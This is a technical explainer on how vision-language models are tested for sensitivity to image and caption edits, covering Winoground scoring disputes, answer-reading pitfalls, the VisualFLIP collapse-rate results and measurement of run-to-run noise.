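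Thrush and colleagues tested 19 versions of models that were current in 2022. These four include the best on each score:

| | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.5 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.25 | 20.5 | 14.25 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

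Every model was below chance on the image and group scores. This can happen without the model being systematically wrong about the captions, if it gives one photograph higher scores whatever the caption. Suppose *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.27, *c* = 0.34 and *d* = 0.36. The model scores the right caption higher for each photograph, but it scores the second photograph higher for both captions, so it fails on the image and group scores. Thrush and colleagues suspected something like this on items whose two photographs came from the same series, where most models had a group score of zero.

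### Items that are hard for other reasons

Winoground is meant to test whether models understand how word order changes meaning, but a model can fail an item for other reasons. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) checked all 400 items for other difficulties. In 38, a detail needed for the answer was small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's group score on these was zero. They labelled 56 items as having an unusual image and 50 as having odd wording, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. Some items require outside knowledge, including one where the model has to read the French words for hot and cold. Others are too easy because the reordered words form a fixed expression like "banana split", so the captions are about quite different things.

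That left 171 items with no label. The models did badly on these too, so the extra difficulties don't explain away the original result. Diwan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each label. (Their definitions of the text and image scores are the reverse of those in the original paper, which matters to anyone comparing the two.)

They also found that the group score could hide large differences between models. When each model had to pick the photograph that best fit a caption from all 800, the right one was among CLIP's first five choices 72.4% of the time, compared with 45.0% for UNITER and 18.6% for LXMERT. In the same paper, all three models' group scores were between 2.75% and 9.5%.

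One of their labels matters for scoring because it covers items in which a caption fits both photographs, or neither very well, and only a comparison shows where it belongs. The crowd workers who provided the human scores saw one photograph and one caption at a time and answered whether they matched. All ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its photographs. Diwan and colleagues point out that even a perfect respondent who judges each combination alone could get no credit for such an item. Thrush and colleagues expected the human scores to be substantially higher if people saw both photographs and both captions together.

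### The dispute over strict group scores

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score systematically understates what models can do. They propose to treat each set as a matching task in which every caption goes with exactly one image. A two-by-two set has two possible matchings, the right one with total similarity *a* + *d* and the wrong one with *b* + *c*. The model passes if

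*a* + *d* > *b* + *c*.

With random scores, either total is equally likely to be larger, so the chance level is 1/2. Three images and three captions have six possible matchings, so the chance level falls to 1/6, compared with 1/60 for the strict group score.

A set that passes the strict test always passes this one, since *a* > *b* and *d* > *c* together imply *a* + *d* > *b* + *c*. The reverse isn't true. The model in the example above fails the strict test but passes the matching test, by 0.66 to 0.61, because its general preference for the second photograph adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which uses matching to train a safety model, describes the same cancellation for a constant added to all the scores for one label.

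The change of scoring makes a large difference on Winoground:

| | Group score (%) | Matching score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 69.75 | 91.38 |
| SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP | 10.25 | 67.00 |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 |
| Guessing | 16.67 | 50.00 |

Part of the rise comes from the higher chance level. SigLIP-B16's 67% is about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score, and CLIP-B16's 60% is a fifth of the way. Both models had scored below chance, so these are real improvements, but they are much smaller than they look in the raw scores. On the same scale, GPT-4.1 rises from 64% to 83%.

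GPT-4.1's Winoground result doesn't establish that it is better than people at this task, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the first to exceed human performance. The human figure, 85.5%, is a strict group score from people who never saw the two photographs together. The human matching score must be at least as high and could be much higher.

The main objection to the matching score is that it uses information a model doesn't normally have, namely that each caption fits exactly one image in the set. If a model is fairly sure that a caption fits the first photograph and slightly less sure that it fits the second, this constraint rules out one of the two matches. A user who uploads one photograph and asks one question provides no such constraint. Suppose a model is asked about a fracture on each of two X-rays, only one of which shows a fracture, and answers "yes" both times. It has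 misled one patient, even if it gave "yes" a higher probability for the X-ray with the fracture.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much the grouping contributes by mixing all the images and captions of a benchmark together and having SigLIP-B16 find the best one-to-one matching for the whole collection. Its score fell from 67.00% to 44.38% on Winoground and from 81.48% to 39.63% on MMVP-VLM, another benchmark of two-by-two sets, but stayed at 88.00% on ColorSwap, which tests word order with colours. The grouping therefore helps a lot on the first two. But guessing among hundreds of captions would get almost nothing right, so the 44.38% on Winoground shows that the similarity scores contain a good deal of correct information that the strict group score misses. This version still assumes one caption per image.

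They also note that a tester can turn a matching result into a strict one by training the model on the matchings it chose until its individual scores agree with them. The model then passes the strict test on every set it had matched correctly. But this training uses the test items and their grouping, so the result is still weak evidence of how the original model would answer a single question.

An audit of how a model behaves in use should therefore report pair accuracy or the strict group score as its main result. Reporting a matching score as well helps diagnose failures. If the matching score is high but the strict score is low, the model can tell the images apart but generally prefers one answer or image, as GPT-4o did on NaturalBench. If both scores are near chance, there is no evidence that the model can tell the images apart.

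### Hard answers and continuous scores

A similar choice arises with models that answer questions. A tester can record the answer itself, called a *hard answer*, or use the probabilities behind it. For a yes/no question, a common continuous score is the *margin*,

*m* = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no),

where *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. The margin is zero when both are equally likely and positive when "yes" is more likely.

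Suppose the margin is 3.0 for the first image and 0.5 for the second. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" has fallen from 95% to 62%. A model that always gives its more likely answer will still answer "yes" both times, so the flip rate will not include this change. If the margin had instead gone from 0.1 to −0.1, the answer would have changed, although the probability of "yes" fell only from 52% to 48%. Comparing margins detects changes of any size, including those that don't cross zero and so leave the answer the same.

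In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) give examples of changes that mostly don't show up in hard answers. They took questions with the gold answer "yes" from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph, and blacked out the object. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 96% of the questions before the edit and 90% after it. A black silhouette can reveal the object, but the model still answered "yes" to 74% when they blacked out the whole rectangle around it. Both edits lowered the margins of the models they examined, so support for "yes" weakened even where the answer stayed the same.

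The margin has the opposite weakness, because it can move after almost any change to the image, even one irrelevant to the question. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) audits models by swapping chest X-rays while keeping the written report. The margin moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials, but the answer changed in only 4.7%. Someone who relies on the answer is affected only when it changes.

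If the gold answers are known, the tester can also check whether the margin moves in the right direction by counting how often it is higher for the image whose gold answer is "yes". The chance level is 1/2. Like the matching score, this count is unaffected by a general preference for "yes", so it measures whether the model can tell the images apart, not whether it answers correctly.

Continuous scores also require probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because probabilities were not available for GPT-5 when they wrote their paper in September 2025.

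### How reading the first token can mislead

A model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Testers often compute the margin from the probabilities for the first token of the reply. This is quick, but it works only if the first token is the answer and the scoring program looks for it in the right form.

A model's vocabulary can contain several tokens for the same word, such as "yes", "Yes" and each of these with a space in front. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) examined a scoring rule that compares the tokens for lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space. Across 9,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced either token, because it always began with a capitalised word with a space in front. On the hardest third of POPE, the rule wrongly scored 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes".

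This lowered the model's F1 from 82.2 to 76.1. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. Five of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed reported improvements smaller than this 6.1-point drop on the same questions. None of the six describes how it read the answers, so we can't tell whether the problem affected them. In an answer-changing pair, this misreading turns a correct "yes" and "no" into two "yes" answers, so the model appears to ignore the image.

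F1 can also make such errors hard to notice. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7 but a pair accuracy of zero.

First-token scoring can also fail on counting questions. According to *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026), every number that SmolVLM and LLaVA-1.5 had to choose from begins with the same token, a space. A tester who scores the chicken question by the first token therefore can't tell whether the model is about to answer "2" or "3".

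The prompt can also conflict with the scoring. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, studied multiple-choice tests in which the prompt ends with "Let me think step by step." but the program reads the probabilities of the answer letters before the model has written any reasoning. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, this cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 80.76% to 45.48%. The model chose the first option 93.54% of the time, even when they shuffled the options. Letting it write out its reasoning before answering brought accuracy back to 75.24%.

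The losses varied widely. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 points on the ScienceQA questions with images, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained almost 6 points on another benchmark. In a paired test, a model that picks the first option for both images would look completely insensitive to the difference between them, even though the fault is in the scoring.

For text-only questions, *My Answer is C* (2024) had already found that first-token scores often misrepresent the answer a model goes on to write, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were less affected by changes to the prompt.

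The safest main measure is therefore the model's full written answer, supplemented by the margin. The tester should check on a sample of items that a positive margin goes with a written "yes". Written answers need checking too. One program scored InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, by searching its replies for the first "yes" or "no". The text it searched did not begin with the answer, so InstructBLIP got the same F1 as a model that always answers "yes". *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* also describes a run in which all ten replies were empty because the model had used up its eight-token limit on reasoning.

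That paper's scoring program includes a general test for such faults. It shuffles the answers among the questions and checks that the score falls to chance. For pairs, the chance level depends on how often the model answers "yes". If it does so 76% of the time, pair accuracy after shuffling should be about 0.76 × 0.24, or 18%, not 25%.

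## Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

Answer-changing pairs alone can't expose a model that changes its answer after every edit, and answer-preserving pairs alone can't expose one that never changes it. A tester therefore has to make both relevant and irrelevant edits and report a flip rate for each. The two rates give four profiles:

| | Keeps its answer after irrelevant edits | Changes its answer after irrelevant edits |
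| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes its answer after relevant edits | Sensitive to the relevant detail | Unstable |
| Keeps its answer after relevant edits | Inattentive | Misdirected |

In the question about the chicken's legs, adding a leg is the relevant edit and repainting the fence is the irrelevant one. An unstable model changes its answer after both edits, and an inattentive model changes it after neither. A misdirected model still answers "2" when the chicken gains a leg but changes its answer when the fence changes colour. Most real models fall between these extremes, so how often a model changes its answer after each type of edit is more informative than the label. Neither rate measures whether the answers are right, so the tester also needs pair accuracy.

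Image classifiers had both faults before vision-language models existed. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found that they were too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and too insensitive to many that do. Reducing one fault can worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that training classifiers to withstand small perturbations made them keep their answers even when the content had changed. A developer who tests only whether answers stay the same could therefore think a model is improving when it is becoming less sensitive to changes that matter.

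Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, applied both kinds of edit to question answering on a large scale. They used an image generator to remove objects from photographs. When the object had nothing to do with the question, the three models they tested changed their answers in 6.5%, 7.9% and 17.9% of cases. For counting questions, they removed one of the objects to be counted, so each model's answer should have gone down by exactly one. It failed to do so in 78–81% of cases. (This is not a flip rate, since an answer that went down by two also counted as a failure.)

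Removing an irrelevant object sometimes corrected a wrong answer, in 6.9% of cases for the least stable model. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the removed object must have influenced the original answer, because a random disturbance would almost never lead the model to the right answer out of 3,000 possible ones. But their estimate treats all 3,000 as equally likely. On a yes/no question only two are plausible, and a slight disturbance could easily push the model from the wrong one to the right one.

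More recently, to find models that make little use of images, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that the question was about. Across six models and three benchmarks, this left next-token probabilities nearly unchanged on 40–97% of samples. On these samples, a simple classifier using the output of the model's vision component correctly classified images as blurred or not 72–79% of the time, yet the model's most likely token changed in only 2–11% of cases.

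Zhou and colleagues blurred whole images in seven steps and looked for answers that never changed. Random guessing on a yes/no question would match the original answer on one blurred image half the time, but on all seven only once in 128 tries, so luck explains few of these cases. But a blurred bus still looks like a bus, and a model that keeps answering "bus" may be right. Keeping the old answer is clearly a mistake after an edit that gives the question a new gold answer, which blurring does not do.

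### When an irrelevant edit isn't irrelevant

If an edit meant to preserve the answer changes it, a model that answers correctly will look unstable. *VICO* (2026), a method for making the same question easier or harder by editing its image, gives an example. The question was where a street lamp stood relative to a sculpture, and the answer was "left of". After an image generator redrew the scene, the answer became "right of", and the picture contained several lamps and several sculpture-like objects, so it was unclear which ones the question meant. *VICO* avoids this by editing only regions away from the objects the question is about.

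Agarwal and colleagues treated an object as irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. That rule can fail too, because a car matters to the question "Is it safe to cross?" even though the question doesn't mention it. The team had three people check 4,960 of the edited items, and all three agreed that the old answer still held in 91% of them, so some of the changed answers in the test may have been justified.

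### Mistakes that irrelevant edits can't reveal

Suppose a model reads every bar in a chart as 10 units taller than it is. It reads a bar of 40 as 50, and it still reads 50 if the tester changes the colours or the font, so it looks reliable. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, show that no collection of answer-preserving edits can expose such a mistake if it doesn't depend on the chart's style.

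A tester can expose a consistent reading error by changing the chart's data, without knowing the correct answer. For example, a model that reads every bar as 10 units too tall will read a bar of 40 as 50. If the tester doubles every value, the reading should double to 100, but the model reads the new bar of 80 as 90, which reveals the error. Adding 20 to every value would not reveal it, because the reading would also rise by exactly 20, to 70. The reverse is true of a model that reads every bar as 50% taller than it is. Doubling the values doubles its reading from 60 to 120, but adding 20 raises its reading to 90 instead of 80.

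Suppose the model reads a true value *a* as *αa* + *β*. Multiplying the data by *c* produces a mismatch of *β*(1 − *c*), and adding *δ* produces one of *δ*(*α* − 1). If *c* is not 1 and *δ* is not 0, both mismatches are zero only when *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, which means the model reads the chart correctly. The two edits together therefore catch every mistake of this form if the tester tolerates no deviation. Khanbayov and Kurban allow 5%, so small mistakes can pass. Of 200 wrong answers they classified by hand, 151 had this form and 49 were label mix-ups.

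Swapping labels A and B doesn't reveal that a model always confuses them, because its answer changes just as a correct answer would. Rotating the labels, so that each moves along by one place, works better when there are at least five. On 150 charts with six labels, the rotation flagged 44.0% of cases and the swap flagged 5.3%. Khanbayov and Kurban say this roughly eightfold difference matches their theory, in which the swap misses 48 of the 720 possible label arrangements and the rotation misses 6. But the theory's ratio compares the mistakes each edit misses, while the experiment measured the ones each edit catches. If all 720 arrangements were equally likely, the swap would catch 93% and the rotation 99%. The experiment therefore supports using the rotation, but not the predicted size of its advantage.

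### How VisualFLIP is built

The VisualFLIP benchmark of Zhu and colleagues has 687 answer-changing pairs, some of which also have irrelevant edits as a control. The relevant edits change the number of objects (146 pairs), an attribute such as a colour or a printed value (273), a position or path (150), or a visible rule such as the axis of a mirror (118).

Programs drew 515 of the pairs. Each of their 13 templates generates a scene description, changes one fact in it, draws both versions and computes both answers. The other 172 pairs start from MathVision, a collection of mathematics problems with images. To remove questions that a model could answer from the text alone, Zhu and colleagues replaced the whole image with noise and discarded the question if the probabilities of the answer options barely changed. A model then listed the relevant objects and their properties, and people corrected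 the list. The next step was to plan the smallest edit that would give a definite new answer, or to reject the question if there was none. An image generator then made the edit.

People checked that the answer clearly changed within each finished pair and that nothing else relevant differed. Zhu and colleagues dropped pairs with visible editing faults and pairs that showed "ceiling behavior", meaning that they were too easy to separate the models. Scores on the remaining pairs are useful for comparing models but may understate how well models handle such edits in general. The checks did not include similarity measures or a study with independent annotators. Zhu and colleagues also warn that models related to those used to build the benchmark could have an advantage.

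### Pair accuracy and collapse rate

Pair accuracy alone can't tell a model that repeats its answer from one that changes it to something wrong. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports a flip rate beside pair accuracy for this reason. Zhu and colleagues instead report the *collapse rate*, which covers only pairs in which the model got at least one image right:

collapse rate = (pairs with at least one right answer and the same answer twice) / (pairs with at least one right answer).

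Suppose a model is right on both images in 50 of 100 pairs. In 20 pairs it is right on one image and gives the same answer for the other, in 10 it is right on one and gives a different wrong answer for the other, and in 20 it is wrong on both. Its pair accuracy is 50% and its collapse rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The collapse rate leaves out the 20 pairs with two wrong answers so that a model that can't do the task isn't counted as one that failed to notice the edit.

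A low collapse rate can also come from guessing. A model that picks one of *k* options at random for each image is right at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*k*)² = (2*k* − 1)/*k*².

To collapse, it must give the same answer twice, and that answer must be the gold answer for one of the images. There are two such answers, and it gives each of them twice with probability 1/*k*², so the probability of a collapse is 2/*k*². Dividing this by the first probability gives an expected collapse rate of

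2/(2*k* − 1).

A random guesser's collapse rate is 67% with two options, 22% with five and 11% with ten. With ten options, the guesser would have about the same collapse rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro had on VisualFLIP (10.1%), but its pair accuracy would be 1%, compared with 77.1% for Gemini. A model that always gives the same answer has a collapse rate of 100% regardless of the number of options. VisualFLIP mixes multiple-choice questions with questions that ask for a number or a word, so no single chance level applies to the whole benchmark.

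### Results for 24 models

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests in May 2026, so models released since then are missing. They sent the two images of each pair in separate calls, with the randomness setting at zero, and asked for the answer without written reasoning. These are some of the results:

| | Per-image accuracy (%) | Pair accuracy (%) | Collapse rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5 | 81.2 | 7.3 |
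| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3 | 80.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0 | 28.4 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 46.9 | 23.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7 | 9.2 | 53.0 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash solved more than three times as many pairs as GPT-4o. When GPT-4o got at least one image right, it gave the same answer to both images about half of the time. The best models of 2026 rarely do this, so it would be out of date to say that vision-language models generally ignore edits that should change the answer. The best models still have weak areas. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 90.5% of the attribute pairs but only 68.6% of the pairs with a changed rule, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74.0% of the attribute pairs but only 43.2% of the counting pairs.

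Tools for inspecting the image more closely didn't help small models much. Five of the systems were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to use such tools. Their pair accuracy ranged from 7.1% to 10.6%, compared with 9.2% for the original model, and their collapse rates ranged from 42.6% to 53.0%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to correct the fault in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by training. They rewarded the model when masking the relevant region changed its output probabilities. Their table shows the collapse rate falling from 53.0% to 44.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 42.6% with the extra reward. But the 53.0% is an average weighted by the number of pairs in each category, while the other two figures weight all categories equally. With equal weights, the original rate is 48.8%, so the total improvement is about six points, most of it from the ordinary training. They trained each version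 only once, so the further 1.5 points from the extra reward could be chance.

### Missing answers and Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6 has the lowest collapse rate of all 24 models but solved only 41.6% of the pairs. Its per-image accuracy makes it possible to work out what happened in the rest. The share of pairs with at least one right answer is twice the per-image accuracy minus the pair accuracy, which for Kimi is 2 × 54.8 − 41.6 = 68.0%. Multiplying this by the collapse rate gives the share of all pairs in which it was right once and repeated itself, 2.0%. The same calculation for two other models gives:

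| Share of all pairs (%) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4o | Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both answers right | 78.6 | 23.3 | 41.6 |
| One right, same answer twice | 5.2 | 35.7 | 2.0 |
| One right, other answer different or missing | 6.4 | 11.5 | 24.4 |
| Both wrong or missing | 9.8 | 29.5 | 32.0 |

Kimi was right on exactly one image in 26.4% of pairs, but gave the same answer for both images in only about one in 13 of these. If it had picked its wrong answers at random from five options, it would have repeated its answer in one in four. Random repeats would be rarer on questions with many possible answers, but missing answers are another likely reason for Kimi's low rate. According to the appendix, a reply with no readable answer, typically one cut off at the 4,096-token limit, counts as neither right nor a repetition. If the other answer in the pair is right, the pair stays in the denominator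 of the collapse rate but can't count as a collapse. The appendix includes a caveat that this makes the rate too low for models with many cut-off replies, but it doesn't list such replies by model.

Suppose the other answer was missing in all of the 24.4%. Leaving these pairs out would raise Kimi's collapse rate from 2.9% to only 4.5%. But if Kimi had finished its replies and repeated its answer in every one of these pairs, the rate would be 39%. So the 2.9% rate doesn't show that Kimi is especially good at noticing edits. Testers should report the number of missing answers alongside the collapse rate and rerun those calls with a higher token limit.

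### The size of the edit

For some of the counting and spatial templates, Zhu and colleagues changed progressively more of the elements that determined the answer. The collapse rate fell as the edits grew, so models were most likely to repeat their answer when the decisive change was small. The rate also varied by more than 30 points between tasks; it was high for tracing paths and connections and lower for arithmetic.

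These results make it harder to read a collapse as a sign that a model ignores images and relies on the text. A model that uses the image but can't detect a small gap in a maze would also repeat its answer, and would stop once the gap was wider. Zhu and colleagues accept that the collapse rate doesn't separate poor perception from reliance on the text or on memorised problems. Testing people on the same edits would at least show which ones are hard to see.

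### Both images in one conversation

Zhu and colleagues also ran a two-turn test with ten of the larger models. Each model answered the question about the original image and then, in the same conversation, received the edited image with the same question. Here the collapse rate measures how often a model repeats its first answer even though the gold answer has changed.

| | Pair accuracy, separate calls (%) | Pair accuracy, two turns (%) | Collapse rate, separate calls (%) | Collapse rate, two turns (%) |
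| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 76.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2 | 49.3 | 6.8 | 39.2 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.7 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.7 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 31.0 | 50.6 | 13.2 |

Qwen3.6-Plus was among the best models when it saw the images separately, but it often repeated its earlier answer when that answer was in the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost unaffected, and GPT-4o did better. The two collapse rates have different denominators, so small differences between them mean little. The two-turn test appears to have allowed only 1,024 tokens per reply, which could account for part of the drop in pair accuracy. This limit can't explain the extra repetitions, because a missing answer doesn't count as a repetition.

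GPT-4o may have benefited from being able to compare the images. Or it may have inferred that the answer had changed because the same question was repeated with a second image. The answer always changes in VisualFLIP, so a model could lower its collapse rate just by never giving the same answer twice. Mixing answer-preserving pairs into the two-turn test would expose this strategy.

### The control with irrelevant edits

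The irrelevant edits in VisualFLIP match the relevant ones in size. According to the project page, 140 of the 687 pairs have such an edit. Five models took this test:

| | Answer changed after relevant edits (%) | Answer changed after irrelevant edits (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96 | 2 | 94 |
| GLM-4.6V | 77 | 18 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76 | 20 | 56 |
| Grok 4.3 | 76 | 25 | 51 |
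| GPT-5-mini | 81 | 40 | 41 |

Qwen3.6-Plus comes close to behaving like a model that is sensitive to the relevant detail. GPT-5-mini has the second-highest flip rate on relevant edits, so it would have ranked above GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL-235B and Grok 4.3 in a test without irrelevant edits. But it also changed its answer after 40% of the irrelevant edits, so many of its changes after relevant edits may have been unrelated to the relevant detail.

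Because the edits match in size, the amount of change in the image can't explain the large differences. For these five models, the control is good evidence that answers depend on the part of the image that matters. The control does not explain why GPT-5-mini's answers are so unstable. The irrelevant edit may have affected them, or they may vary even when the image stays the same. Setting randomness to zero, as was done here, doesn't guarantee identical replies from a commercial service, and Zhu and colleagues don't report sending the same image repeatedly. Without such a test to measure the noise floor, we can't tell how much of the 40% the edits caused.

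The control pairs also seem to differ from the rest. On the full benchmark, Qwen3-VL-235B was right at least once in 72% of pairs and repeated its answer in 47.7% of those, or 34% of all pairs. It therefore changed its answer in at most 66% of pairs, but its flip rate in the control is 76%. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus also exceed their full-benchmark maximums, by about three and two points respectively. The relevant edits in the control were probably easier to notice than average, so the control's results may not carry over to harder pairs.

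### A fixed image with altered captions

The same test works with the image fixed and the text varied. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision–Language Models*, applied it to nine models that score how well a caption fits an image, as CLIP does. Lee took 40,000 photographs with five captions each and generated paraphrases of the captions ("In this image, a cat sits on a bike") and altered versions in which one word for an object, a colour or a number had changed ("A person sits on a bike"). A good model should give the paraphrase nearly the same score as the original and the altered caption a lower one.

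Lee uses three measures. The *invariance error* is the average absolute difference between the original caption's score and the scores of its paraphrases. The *sensitivity gap* is the average of the original's score minus the altered caption's score. The *positive rate* is the share of comparisons in which the original scores higher, where chance is 50%.

| | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate (%) |
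| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8 |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6 |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9 |
| SigLIP base (224-pixel version) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4 |

Models' scores span different ranges, so an invariance error means little unless it is compared with the same model's sensitivity gap. Changing a fact moved EVA02-CLIP's score six times as far as rewording the caption did, but moved CLIP ViT-B/16's only three times as far. CLIP ViT-B/16's results also depended more on wording. When Lee reworded the altered captions too, its positive rate dropped to 74.7%, while EVA02-CLIP's stayed at 90.0%. Changed numbers were the hardest to detect, with CLIP ViT-B/16 preferring the original caption in only 66.5% of those comparisons, compared with 95.5% when an object was changed.

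On these figures SigLIP is unstable, since paraphrases changed its scores substantially and it scored the true caption higher no more often than chance. The set-up is worth checking before accepting this. SigLIP2's positive rate was 68% for alterations of medium strength but only 12% for the strongest, where a model insensitive to the change would score about 50%. In the four examples that Lee prints, SigLIP gives negative scores even to correct captions, and it always gives a higher score to a caption in which "person" has replaced an animal or a train. A fault in how the program prepared captions for these models might produce such results. Running the same program on a standard matching task, where Lee notes that SigLIP does well, would help rule that out.

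A few of the altered captions may also still be true, because the program replaces words without using the photograph. It can change "dog" to "person" in the caption of a picture that shows both. The test covers only models that output a score. For models that write answers, *PARC* (2025) found a similar asymmetry in text and images, with simple rewordings doing less damage than changes that altered the expected answer.

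## Repeating the same input to measure noise

A tester would have to submit the same question and image several times to find out how many of GPT-5-mini's changed answers in VisualFLIP were due to chance. The flip rate across these repeats is the *noise floor*. Subtracting it from the flip rate under changed inputs gives the *excess flip rate*, which estimates how many flips the change caused.

### Why identical requests get different answers

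The most familiar reason a model gives different answers to the same input is sampling. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, two identical requests get different answers 48% of the time. Testers can usually switch this off by setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to 0. The software then always takes the most likely token.

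Replies can still differ at temperature 0 because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real systems keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the service is.

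Such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But the model continues from whatever it has already written, so one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer has thousands of chances for this to happen. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) attribute the variation they saw at temperature 0 to batching. Users of a commercial service can't observe its batches, so the paper relies on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, for this explanation.

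Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, warn that providers can update a model without changing its version name. If that happens after the repeated inputs are run but before the changed ones, the update will look like an effect of the changed input. Alternating repeated and changed inputs over the same period protects against this. Paruchuri and colleagues also found that the interfaces for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models rejected attempts to set the temperature.

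Some providers return a *system fingerprint*, a code that identifies the configuration of the servers that produced a reply. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 fingerprints for one model and eight for another. Runs with the same fingerprint disagreed at least as much as runs with different ones, so an unchanged fingerprint doesn't guarantee identical replies, and configuration changes don't explain the variation they measured.

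### What a shared seed can and can't match

Some services accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. A tester might use the same seed for both images in a pair, hoping that chance will affect both answers in the same way.

This works fairly well for one-word answers. Suppose the model's probability of "yes" is 0.60 for the first image and 0.64 for the second, and the software answers "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below that probability. If both images use the same random number, the answers differ only when it falls between 0.60 and 0.64, which happens 4% of the time. If each image uses a separate random number, the answers differ 47% of the time.

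In longer replies, the random numbers soon stop lining up with the same words. If the reply about the second image has one extra word near the beginning, every later random number applies to a different word, so the number used to choose the answer in one reply may be used to choose a comma in the other. After the extra word, the shared seed does little to keep the two replies alike.

Reusing a seed can also make the measured noise floor too low. The same input with the same seed gives nearly identical replies, so the floor is close to zero. Replies to two different images still vary at random even with a shared seed, and subtracting this floor would attribute that variation to the images. Using a new seed for every call, in both the control and the test, avoids the problem.

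### Facet-Probe

Paruchuri and colleagues used repetition as a control in Facet-Probe, an audit of whether models change their answers when the same material is reordered. They tested 18 models, six commercial and 12 open-weight, on 12 datasets in May 2026. The audit reorders five kinds of material: multiple-choice options, evidence passages, documents found by a search, images in a set, and mixed sequences of text and images.

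Each item went to the model in six orderings, and it counted as a flip if the six answers were not all the same. When the options moved, the program compared the content of the chosen option, because the letter of the right answer moves too. (Two images can be arranged in only two ways, so for such items some of the six calls were exact repeats.)

Reordering images can change the correct answer to a question like "What is in the second image?" Paruchuri and colleagues therefore removed questions that referred to an image's position. This eliminated 52 of the 70 items from the Mantis-Eval dataset but only five of 200 from MedFrameQA, a set of medical questions that each involve several images.

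These are the flip rates for some of the models, in percent:

| | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Mixed | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
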